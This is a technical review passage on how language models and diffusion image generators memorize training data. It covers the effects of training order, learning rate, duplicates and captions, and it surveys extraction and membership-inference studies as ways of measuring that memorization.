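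A latent memory may also be a sequence that the model only just fails to reproduce closely enough to pass the copying test. The latent sequences had a much lower loss than the unmemorized ones. One early mistake may leave the model's output 50 edits away from the original, even though a tiny change in the weights may be enough to correct it. A stricter control would have used unseen sequences with an equally low loss.

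In 2026, Eichin and colleagues repeated the copying test on Pythia sequences from an existing list of memorized text, and between 10% and 20% failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong, and the researchers suspected that small numerical differences in hardware and software were the cause. Leybzon tested 1.2 million sequences on 112 checkpoints of OLMo 7B and found that 44,559 passed at one or more checkpoints, but only 26,423 passed at the last.

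Sequences that OLMo could complete early in training were more likely to stay completable later. This doesn't show that early samples leave lasting traces, because Leybzon recorded when the model could complete a sequence, not when it had trained on it. For instance, the model could complete 1,127 sequences at every checkpoint after the untrained one. The first of those checkpoints came less than 1% of the way through training, before the model could have seen most of these sequences, so it must have completed many of them from templates or copies elsewhere.

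If a model fails a copying test at one checkpoint, training has not necessarily erased the sample, because further training, or even different hardware, may change the result. Duan and colleagues suggest checking the loss, which separated latent sequences from unmemorized ones without any change to the weights. Like other membership tests, this check needs reference models. A negative result would show only that this attack fails.

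## Whether samples presented late are more exposed

If a sample's effect on a model fades as training continues, the finished model should expose more about the samples presented last. The first test of this recency effect on large language models found no sign of it. Later studies found the effect in the same models by measuring probabilities instead of word-for-word copying. It is usually tiny for any one passage, but it can be large when a text has many copies that all appear late in training.

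### A prediction and a null result

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the Pythia models in *Pythia* and used them to test whether training order affects memorization. They had expected it to, because they pictured a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, as adding new information to an internal space and then reworking all of it. Text from late in training would have less time to merge with everything else, so the model would be more likely to retain it word for word.

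They ran the copying test described earlier on every training sequence, with a prompt of 32 tokens and a continuation of 32. Then they divided the sequences, in training order, into batches of 512 and counted the memorized ones in each. If the model memorizes every sequence with the same small probability, wherever it appears, these counts follow a Poisson distribution:

P(k memorized sequences in a batch) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

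Here μ is the average count. The researchers compared the observed counts with the best-fitting Poisson distribution in a quantile-quantile plot, which sets the sorted observations against the values the formula predicts. A good fit gives a straight line. The largest model's counts fitted very well for both the original and the deduplicated training data, so the researchers concluded that order has little influence on memorization.

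But this plot is poorly suited to detecting a moderate trend, because sorting the counts discards the order of the batches. A rising rate shows up only as a slightly wider spread. According to the counts in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, the largest model memorized about 1.3% of its sequences, or 6.6 per batch of 512. Suppose the average had climbed steadily from 5.9 at the start of training to 7.2 at the end. The standard deviation of the counts would have been 2.59 instead of 2.56, a difference too small to see in a plot. Yet the second half of training would have contained about 94,000 more memorized sequences than the first, a difference of nearly 70 standard errors. Counting the memorized sequences in each half would have been a much more sensitive test.

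The choice of measure also made an effect harder to detect. About 84% of the sequences that the largest model memorized from the deduplicated data had more than five copies. These copies appeared at random points in training, so the position of any one copy is a poor guide to when the model was last trained on the text. The deduplicated data also ran out before training ended, so nearly half of the sequences were used a second time.

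### The same models, measured by probability

Lesci and colleagues re-examined the Pythia models with a more sensitive measure, the log-probability a model gives to a whole training sequence. They distinguish three kinds of memorization by when they measure it. *Instantaneous* memorization is the effect of training on a batch, measured right afterwards. *Persistent* memorization is what remains at a later checkpoint, and *residual* memorization is what remains at the end of training.

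As mentioned earlier, the researchers subtract the change in held-out text over the same period. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate:

memorization = (batch's score now − batch's score just before training on it) − (held-out score now − held-out score at that earlier time)

Take an invented batch that the model trains on just after step 40,000. The scores are average log-probabilities, in nats, for sequences of 2,048 tokens:

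| | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 60,000 | Step 95,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the batch | −4,600 | −4,570 | −4,552 | −4,485 |
| Score of held-out text | −4,620 | −4,610 | −4,580 | −4,510 |
| Gain of the batch since step 40,000 | | 30 | 48 | 115 |
| Gain of held-out text since step 40,000 | | 10 | 40 | 110 |
| Estimated memorization | | 20 | 8 | 5 |

Instantaneous memorization is 20 nats, persistent memorization at step 60,000 is 8, and residual memorization is 5. The batch was already 20 nats ahead before the model trained on it, because it happened to contain easier text, so comparing the two groups only at the end would give 25 nats instead of 5.

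Lesci and colleagues applied this to all eight sizes of Pythia trained on deduplicated data. Their main analysis covers the first epoch, which ended at step 95,000. The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated the batches between two consecutive checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group and 2,000 held-out sequences for comparison.

Training on each group produced instantaneous memorization, which was stronger early in training, when the learning rate was higher. Averaged over all groups, persistent memorization levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on the text. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed no persistent memorization. At the end of the epoch, memorization of many earlier groups was no longer statistically significant, and memorization was strongest for the last groups, a recency effect that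 the Pythia developers had predicted.

An average over 100 sequences is noisy, so an effect may exist even where the estimate is not significant. The levelling off suggests that the model retains some of its memorization of early samples. If so, text from the first tenth of training is not much safer than text from the middle, and most of the extra exposure affects text from roughly the last quarter of the epoch.

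Lesci and colleagues suspect that their result differs from the earlier one because of the measure and the statistics. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) now describes the original prediction as confirmed, citing the study by Lesci and colleagues and another that took an unexpected approach.

### Reading the training order from a finished model

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to help a developer prove that someone else's product runs on the developer's model. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that still shows earlier writing under the latest text. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model built independently cannot reflect that random order. So if a suspect model gives higher probabilities to passages that came later in the developer's training run,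 it must derive from that run.

For each of many training passages, the researchers subtracted the log-probability under an unrelated reference model from the log-probability under the suspect model, which removes much of the difference between easy and hard passages. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the passages' positions in the training order. For an independent model, the expected correlation is zero, with chance deviations of about 1/√n for n passages. A correlation of 0.01 over a million passages is therefore ten standard deviations from zero.

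Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. Position therefore accounts for at most 1% of the variation in the ranks, and one can infer almost nothing from it about a single passage. Over enough passages, however, the pattern was clear. They tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo. For 35 of them, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance (the p-value) was at most about one in 100 million. As a control, they checked a Pythia model trained on the original data against the training order of its twin trained on deduplicated data, and the correlation was close to zero.

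The test also showed that the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model labelled "deduplicated", which many researchers use to study training, had almost certainly trained on the original data.

Later training weakened these traces but did not remove them. The order in which one OLMo model saw its samples in the first epoch was still detectable after 544 billion further tokens of training. It was also detectable in a later version, after 2.3 trillion further tokens, though detecting it took four times as much text.

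Hayes and colleagues found the recency effect using membership inference. They trained a model with 140 million weights for one epoch on about seven million web documents, and used 128 reference models to estimate how often an attack would correctly recognize each training sample. Samples from the end of training were recognized more often than earlier ones. Other factors also mattered, since recognition rates for samples from the same step could differ by more than 15 percentage points, and the most vulnerable samples tended to be long.

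### Copying or only a fainter trace

All three results concern probabilities, and a higher probability need not change what a model writes. In the invented example, residual memorization of 5 nats multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by about 150. That averages 0.0024 nats per token over 2,048 tokens, which raises the probability of a typical token by about a quarter of one percent and would almost never change the output of greedy decoding.

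Hayes and colleagues tested whether the samples most vulnerable to membership inference were also vulnerable to extraction. They took the 1,000 samples that the membership inference attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 of which were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the training sample that was easiest to extract, this probability was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the text at least once. Among these samples, those with higher membership scores were not easier to extract. But a model of this size copies little of its training data after one epoch, so we can't infer from this result how presentation order affects copying in a larger model.

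Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether generated text reflects the order of the training data. They had a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights continue short openings from the Pile, and counted how many eight-token runs in the output also occurred in each of the first 100,000 training batches. In text from the checkpoint at step 100,000, runs from later batches were slightly more common, but the researchers needed a lot of output to detect this. The median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, which is no evidence of an effect, and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. In text from the final checkpoint, 43,000 steps later, they found no reliable trace of the order even with 19.2 million tokens.

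The clearest evidence on copying longer passages comes from the timing runs in *Hubble*, because Wei and colleagues controlled when the model saw each text. They trained six additional models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. One model received the added texts only in the first half of training, another only in the second half, and the other four each received them in a single quarter.

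As described earlier, the finished model showed no measurable memorization of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. When the same texts appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more of them, and more became extractable, than when the copies were spread over the whole run. The copies in the last quarter were also four times as close together, so their density may have contributed to this increase. But density cannot explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because the copies were equally dense in both.

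The order of training samples can therefore determine whether a model reproduces a text, provided that the text has many copies and they all fall in one stretch of training. This also explains the original null result, because shuffling ordinary data scatters the copies of a much-repeated text, so at least one usually comes late. A text that occurs once has a definite position in the order, but models reproduce such texts so rarely that nobody has yet measured how its position affects copying.

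### The two effects of the learning rate

The simplest explanation of the recency effect is that the model has had less time to forget later samples, as the forgetting experiments suggest. But the learning rate also changes during training. As in the ImageNet experiments, it sets the size of both a sample's own update and the later updates that make the model forget that sample.

Lesci and colleagues used the learning rate to explain their results. Early in training, when the rate is high, each batch changes the weights a lot, but later batches then overwrite much of that change. Towards the end, when the rate is lower, the model learns less from each batch but also forgets less of it.

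Separating the effect of timing from that of a changing learning rate requires holding the rate fixed. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) did this for fine-tuning in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They divided the training data into ten equal parts and always presented them in the same order. For each part, they then measured how well a membership attack could distinguish 2,000 of its samples from 2,000 that the model had never seen.

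With a fixed learning rate, exposure was much greater for the last parts than for the early ones. With cosine decay, a common schedule that lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, exposure kept rising for a while after the rate had peaked, then dropped sharply because the final updates were too small for the model to retain much from them. Training for two epochs also gave a single peak. Shuffling the data across positions did not change these patterns, so they came from the timing rather than the text.

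A small calculation shows how the same process can produce a peak in the middle of one run and near the end of another. Suppose that a sample's trace is at first proportional to the learning rate η, and that every later step removes a share of it that is also proportional to η:

trace at the end ∝ η when the sample appears × e^(−c × sum of all later learning rates)

The constant c sets how strongly later steps erase a sample's trace. In the first two columns below, c is set so that a sample from the first step of the fixed-rate run keeps 2% of its trace. The third column uses the same c in a run about six times as long. Each value is a share of the trace a sample leaves right after it is presented at the highest learning rate.

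| Share of training completed when the sample appears | Fixed rate | Rate falling in a straight line to zero | The same, in a longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.18 | Below 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With a fixed rate, the trace only grows stronger towards the end. With a falling rate, it peaks halfway through the short run and 80% of the way through the long one. The peak moves closer to the end as the amount to forget increases. This would explain why Lu and colleagues found a rise and fall in fine-tuning, while Lesci and colleagues found that the last batches of a much longer run were the most exposed. The positions of the peaks are only illustrative, because the formula is too simple for a real network, where forgetting starts fast and then slows.

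Another reason for the difference may be that the main analysis by Lesci and colleagues ends at step 95,000, while Pythia's training ran to step 143,000. They treated the second, partial epoch separately. On a cosine schedule, the learning rate would still have been at least a quarter of its peak at step 95,000. Their main result therefore does not cover the last part of training, when the updates were smallest and when the work of Lu and colleagues suggests a decline.

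Another comparison by Hayes and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They attacked two models of the same size after one epoch, when one had finished training and the other had nine epochs left. The attack reached an AUC of 0.678 on the first model but only 0.573 on the second, and the researchers attributed the difference to the models' different learning rates.

### Models that learn to memorize

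A third possibility is that a model gets better at memorizing as it trains, so it memorizes new samples more easily late in training. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested this with data in which there is nothing to learn except the samples themselves. They trained transformers to predict each next bit in 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits. They drew some sequences far more often than others, with the probability of drawing the k-th most common proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

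Rare sequences took longer to memorize but needed fewer presentations. In networks with 12 layers, the number of presentations needed was proportional to k^(−0.7), where k is the sequence's rarity, so a sequence ten times as rare needed a fifth as many. In networks with a single layer, the exponent was −0.85, so such a sequence needed a seventh as many.

Since the model memorizes rare sequences later in training, this suggests that each presentation stores more as training goes on. The researchers estimated how much more. Suppose that the model stores r(t) bits from each presentation at time t, and let R(t) be the sum of r up to that time. The k-th sequence receives a share of R proportional to 1/k and needs a fixed number of bits in all, so R must be proportional to k when the model finishes memorizing it. That moment comes at a time proportional to k^(1−α), where α is the exponent of 0.7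 or 0.85. Combining the two gives

r(t) ∝ t^(α/(1−α))

For the 12-layer networks, the power is about 2.3, so doubling the training time makes each presentation about five times as effective. For the single-layer networks, the power is about 5.7, so doubling the training time makes each presentation about 50 times as effective. This second estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the exponent α, because α is near 1. The growth has an upper limit, which is higher in larger models.

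The rare sequences might have had some other advantage, so Nguyen and colleagues also replaced every sequence with a new random one after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately fell to the level of guessing, which confirms that nothing in the old data helped to predict the new. It then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, an improvement the researchers call *meta-memorization*. The largest single-layer network, with 57 million weights, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

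They traced it to the different roles of two kinds of layer in the network. In a transformer, attention layers gather information from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers process the result at each position. During training, the attention layers learned to identify any sequence from the part already shown, including sequences the network had never been trained on. The feed-forward layers stored what comes next in particular sequences.

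By the end of training on the new data, the network had forgotten the old sequences. But when the researchers restored the feed-forward weights from before the switch and kept the final attention weights, the network predicted the old sequences better than chance. The attention layers had therefore learned something that worked for both sets, and a network that has already learned it needs to store only the sequence itself.

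In this experiment, the network learned late samples faster and had less time to forget them, and both effects made it more likely to memorize them. The learning rate was constant, so it did not contribute.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. These small networks were trained only to memorize, while a language model spends most of its training on patterns that many texts share. Nguyen and colleagues say that structure in the data might strengthen or weaken the effect. Huang and colleagues found that later Pythia checkpoints memorized inserted passages more readily than earlier ones. During Pythia's original training, however, instantaneous memorization fell along with the learning rate. Any increase in how readily the model memorized was too weak to offset the smaller updates, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the recency effect there.

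### Does uptake peak early?

If a model memorizes more readily as training proceeds, but its learning rate falls over the same period, it should memorize new samples most strongly partway through training. The 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues places this peak at 10–20% of the way through. They suggest that before then a model has more unused capacity but has not yet learned the language well enough to store exact wording.

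The only source cited for the figure is a 2024 study of membership inference by Duan, Suri and colleagues (not the team that studied latent memories). The same 2026 paper describes the attacks in that study as barely better than guessing on Pythia models. If the peak refers to the success of those attacks, it rests on small differences between weak results.

Other evidence gives only general support for an early peak. Lesci and colleagues also found stronger uptake early in training than late, but the random-bit experiments, taken literally, would put the peak much later. If readiness grows as t^2.3 and the learning rate falls linearly to zero, their product peaks 70% of the way through training. For a peak at 10–20%, readiness would have to grow very slowly, as t to a power of only 0.1 to 0.25, or stop growing early. Language models may well behave like that, but the figure of 10–20% is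 best treated as unconfirmed.

Even if the model memorized those samples strongly at that point, they would not necessarily be the most exposed in the finished model, because the memorization could fade over the remaining 80% or more of training.

### What to do with data at the end of pretraining

Lesci et al. and Wei et al. both advise developers who must use sensitive text to put it early in training. The Pythia developers found no effect of order but gave the same advice, because a developer can then test an early checkpoint and stop the run if the model has memorized the text.

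Placing a text early in training protects it only if no copies come later. A single overlooked copy near the end would restore much of the exposure, and near-copies could do the same to a lesser degree. The developer would therefore have to find every version of the text to move them all, and could then simply delete them instead. Early placement makes most sense for text that a developer wants the model to learn from but not reproduce verbatim.

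Many developers save their most valuable data for a separate stage at the end of pretraining, during which they lower the learning rate. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 for which this stage differed only in how the developers had shuffled the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of pretraining. From 640 tokens of text written by one version of the 7-billion-weight model, they could usually tell which version had written it (the median p-value was 0.0014). The order of samples within even the last 1% of training therefore has a detectable effect on what a model writes, although this test does not show which samples have more influence.

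The exposure of data in such a stage probably depends on repetition. A text that appears once, when the learning rate is close to zero, may be memorized less than one that appears somewhat earlier. But a small, well-chosen collection is often worth repeating, and several passes through it at the end would resemble the *Hubble* run in which all the copies came in the last quarter. A developer who includes licensed books or private records in this stage should expect more copying than the same number of presentations would cause earlier, and should test for it on the finished model, because checkpoints from before this stage won't have been trained on the data.

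## Image generators: duplicates, captions and length of training

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. At each training step, the program mixes an image x with random noise ε and has the network predict the noise:

noised image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The factor a lies between 1 (no noise) and 0 (pure noise). The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time.

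A network that minimized this loss perfectly would output nothing but its training images. Given a noised picture, its best guess at the original is an average of all the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced that picture, and one image usually has almost all the weight. Suppose that two images of 32 × 32 pixels differ by 0.2 at every pixel, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A viewer would see only static, but the small differences add up over 1,024 pixels, and the true original is typically e^(1,024 × 0.2²/2), or about 800 million, times as likely as the other image. Denoising therefore ends at a training image. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that the perfect network avoids this only if the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This does not explain why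 real diffusion models mostly produce new pictures.

### Much-copied images in Stable Diffusion

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model with 890 million weights trained on 160 million captioned images. They picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 images for each. Different starting noise normally leads to different images, so they suspected a copy whenever at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another.

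The researchers searched only among images with many duplicates in the training data and found 94 near-exact copies. Most of the originals occurred at least 100 times, but because the search left out rarer images, this does not show that an image needs duplicates to be memorized. Duplicates are also far from sufficient, since the model reproduced only about one in 3,700 of the images they tried.

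Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training data. Nasr and colleagues call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, though Stable Diffusion was tested on its 350,000 most duplicated images, a less extreme group. Outliers, images unlike anything else in the training data, give a more telling comparison. Imagen reproduced three of its 500 most unusual images, and each of the three occurred only once in its data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 outliers. The researchers suspect that Imagen copies more because it is larger and was trained for longer on fewer images.

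Removing duplicates also helped less than it had with text. The researchers trained small models on CIFAR-10, generated about a million pictures and found 1,280 of the 50,000 training images among them. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates and retraining, they still found 986. Training on CIFAR-10 runs through the data many times, so even an image without duplicates is repeated often.

Some images seem easy to memorize whatever the model. The researchers ran the same test on a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. This generator copied 361 images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280, compared with about ten expected by chance.

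### Captions as keys

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates from its training data. They gave it 100,000 prompts written by users and compared the output with about 400 million training images. Around 1,200 of the generated images scored above 0.5 on a standard measure of similarity, a level that usually indicates copying. The true number of copies could be higher, since the search covered only 40% of the data, or lower, since some matches shared only a simple texture.

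In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) also extracted training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Webster reports that deduplication had removed many, but not all, of the exact copies that Nasr and colleagues found. The newer systems still produced "template verbatims", which reproduce a training image largely intact. A filter for duplicates can probably miss images that share most of their content but differ in one part, as with the text templates discussed earlier.

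Captions explain part of the memorization that remains after deduplication. A text-to-image model learns to remove noise given a caption, so if a caption always comes with the same image, the model can lower its loss by associating the two. Somepalli and colleagues compare such captions to keys. They found about 50 groups of at least 250 nearly identical images in Stable Diffusion's training data, and version 1.4 reproduced images from these groups only when the captions within the group were also similar.

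One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 images to vary captions and duplicates separately. To measure copying, it calculated each generated image's similarity to the nearest training image and reported the value that only the top 5% exceeded.

| Extra copies | Captions | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| None | One per image | 0.638 |
| Some images five times as frequent | Same caption for every copy | 0.663 |
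| Some images five times as frequent | Different captions for the copies | 0.576 |
| None | About 20 for every image | 0.420 |
| Some images five times as frequent | About 20 for every image | 0.470 |

Duplicating images increases memorization, but varying the captions has a much larger effect. In the last two rows, where the captions are equally varied, extra copies raise the score from 0.420 to 0.470. *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models*, a workshop version of the work, concludes instead that duplicating images without their captions adds nothing to memorization or even reduces it. The third row's score is lower than the first row's, which seems to support this conclusion, but those two rows differ in their captions as well as in their copies.

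Copying also apparently increases when captions are both specific and related to the picture. On a second dataset, with ten classes of object, the models copied least when every image had the caption "An image" and most when each had its own machine-written description. Captions of six random tokens, unique to each image but meaningless, led to less copying than the descriptions. The models also copied simple images more than complex ones, just as language models memorize orderly text more easily.

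### How a prompt brings out a stored image

Deduplication is the natural explanation for why Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies less than version 1.4, but Kim and No (2026) offer another in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. Version 1.4 encodes prompts with CLIP, a text encoder that has 77 positions and produces a vector for each. The vector for the end-of-text marker summarizes the whole prompt. If a prompt is short, the program fills the empty positions with more end markers, so the image network receives the summary dozens of times. All the memorized prompts that earlier work had reported were shorter than 40 tokens, so each gave the network more than 30 near-copies of the summary.

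The researchers collected 458 prompts that reliably produced a training image. Blanking out the vectors for the words left the picture broadly the same. Blanking out the end marker and the padding instead gave a degraded picture that did not resemble the original. When they padded the prompts with exclamation marks and hid the one remaining end marker, copying largely stopped and image quality did not suffer. Version 2.1 uses a different encoder, which does not pad with end markers. Its developers also deduplicated the data, so we cannot work out by comparing the two versions how much each change contributed.

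Image generators usually exaggerate the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance, and the timing of this guidance also affects memorization. At each step, the program predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then moves further in the direction of the difference. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues found in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) that for memorized prompts this difference is unusually large in the early steps and draws almost any starting noise to the same training image. When they kept the guidance off until the difference dropped, they got new images that still fitted the prompt. In one example, starting the guidance at noise level 779 reproduced the training image, but starting it one step later, at 759, did not.

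Both remedies leave the weights unchanged, so the model presumably still stores the training image. Like the length of a prompt to a language model, they affect what the model outputs rather than what it has memorized.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the newest generators. Most research has used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and according to Kim and No, nobody has yet systematically examined the later models Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization.

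### When copying begins

Duplicates and captions help explain which images a model copies, but not why it produces new ones at all. Two teams independently found that the length of training explains much of that.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained a network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The pictures reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began later, and the delay depended on the number of images n:

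start of copying ≈ 300 × n steps

With 1,024 training images, copying starts at about step 307,000, and with 8,192 it starts at about step 2.5 million. With fewer than about 330, copying would start before the model produced good images.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in a much larger network, with half a billion weights, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of copies in the network's output ranged from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for the smaller ones. The proportionality also held when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. A fit to datasets of up to 2,048 images predicted the starting time for 16,384 images to within 12%.

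In another experiment, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces and then generated images from the same starting noise. Before copying began, they produced nearly identical faces, so they must have learned features that faces share. With further training, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces became more like those in its own training set.

In image generators, copying follows overfitting, as it would under the older view of memorization. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, a gap first opened between the losses on training and test images, and copies appeared some time later.

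### Why more images delay copying

Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of 512 images, and copying started after 300 training steps per image in the dataset. By then, the network had trained on each image about 154,000 times, however large the dataset. Perhaps the rule holds because the network needs that many repetitions to start copying an image.

They ruled this out by using the whole dataset in every batch. Each model then trained on every one of its images once per step, yet copying still began later with more images. Favero and colleagues varied the batch size in a small test network from 8 samples to the full 128, and this did not change when copying began.

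The training loss is an average over all n images. To reproduce one image, the network has to learn a sharp local feature that moves slightly noised pictures towards that image and no other. Only one of the n images contributes to this feature, so the gradient towards it is 1/n as strong as it would be if all of them did, and learning it takes n times as many steps. All the images contribute to the features they share, so the time to learn those features does not depend on n.

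Both teams made this precise for simplified models, in which the error splits into independent components that shrink as e^(−λτ) over training time τ. A component with a small λ takes a time of about 1/λ to learn. For the shared components, λ does not depend on n. For the features around single images, Favero and colleagues derived

λ ∝ σ^ν / n

where σ is the noise level, which has to be low for copying, and ν depends on the type of network. The time to learn these features is therefore at least proportional to n/σ^ν. The proof does not cover networks as complicated as real image generators, but it predicts the proportionality that the experiments found.

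The same reasoning suggests that a model should start to copy an image with c copies about c times sooner than an image that occurs once, because the copies make up c/n of the loss. That would fit the results on Stable Diffusion, where copying was concentrated among images with a hundred copies or more, and the finding that language models needed more copies of a text to memorize it when the corpus was larger. This is an extrapolation, though, because the teams derived the rule for datasets in which every image counts equally.

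Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a network's width halved both the time it took to produce good pictures and the time it took to produce its first copies of training images, though they tried only three sizes, up to 16 million weights. If the dataset is too large for the network to represent all the local features, the network should never start copying, however long it trains.

Both teams suggest stopping training before copying starts. Favero and colleagues did so with 16,384 images and found no copies in the output. But their test, which Bonnaire also used, cannot detect copies of duplicated images. It counts an output as a copy only if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest, and a perfect copy of a duplicated image is equally close to both duplicates. Nasr and colleagues, who used a different test, also stopped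 training their CIFAR-10 models when picture quality was best, and those models still reproduced 1,280 training images.

### Why language models seem to memorize sooner

The small language model of Carlini and colleagues had memorized its canary after ten presentations, while the test loss was still falling, whereas the diffusion models of Bonnaire and colleagues went through their images many thousands of times before they copied any. The type of data alone does not explain this difference, because a diffusion model that Favero and colleagues trained on text also improved on unseen text first and began to copy later, at a time proportional to the size of the dataset.

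Small datasets can't explain the delay either, because by the rule above, copying should start earlier when there are fewer images. However, small research datasets do lack the passages repeated thousands of times that account for most of what large language models reproduce verbatim. The contrast is even sharper when measured in epochs, since large language models often train for about one epoch and still memorize some of their data.

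The remaining explanation is the definition of a copy, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Both teams generated samples without a prompt and counted the copies, so they measured what the model does on average. Language model researchers usually test for particular texts instead. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that extraction is harder without a prompt, because nothing steers the model towards a memorized image.

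More sensitive tests find traces of memorization early in the training of diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues ran membership inference on their CIFAR-10 models throughout training, allowing one false alarm per hundred unseen images. The share of training images it identified rose from 7% to nearly 100% while the generated images were still improving. They also planted images of pure noise as canaries, and some reached the highest exposure the test could register, 10 bits, after being inserted into the training set only twice.

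van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, had already found early memorization in another kind of image generator, the variational autoencoder. It compresses an image into a short code, reconstructs the image from the code, and can estimate how probable any given image is. Their score is counterfactual memorization, measured as a difference in log-probability. To estimate it, they split the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and repeated this ten times with new splits. They distinguish memorization, which raises the probability around a single image, from overfitting, which is a property of the whole model.

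In models trained on handwritten digits, the highest memorization scores were already large before any gap opened between training and test loss. With a lower learning rate, no gap appeared, yet one image still had a log-probability of −178 in models trained without it and −97 in models trained with it. Since −97 is about average for that numeral, training on the image had raised its probability from that of a far outlier to that of an ordinary example. Stopping training early would not have fully prevented this memorization.

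Searching the output for copies would not have reliably revealed it either. The difference of 81 nats is only about 0.1 nats per pixel. For a model of celebrity faces, van den Burg and Williams found no strong correlation between their score and a common check for copying, which tests whether generated pictures are closer to a training image than unseen photographs are.
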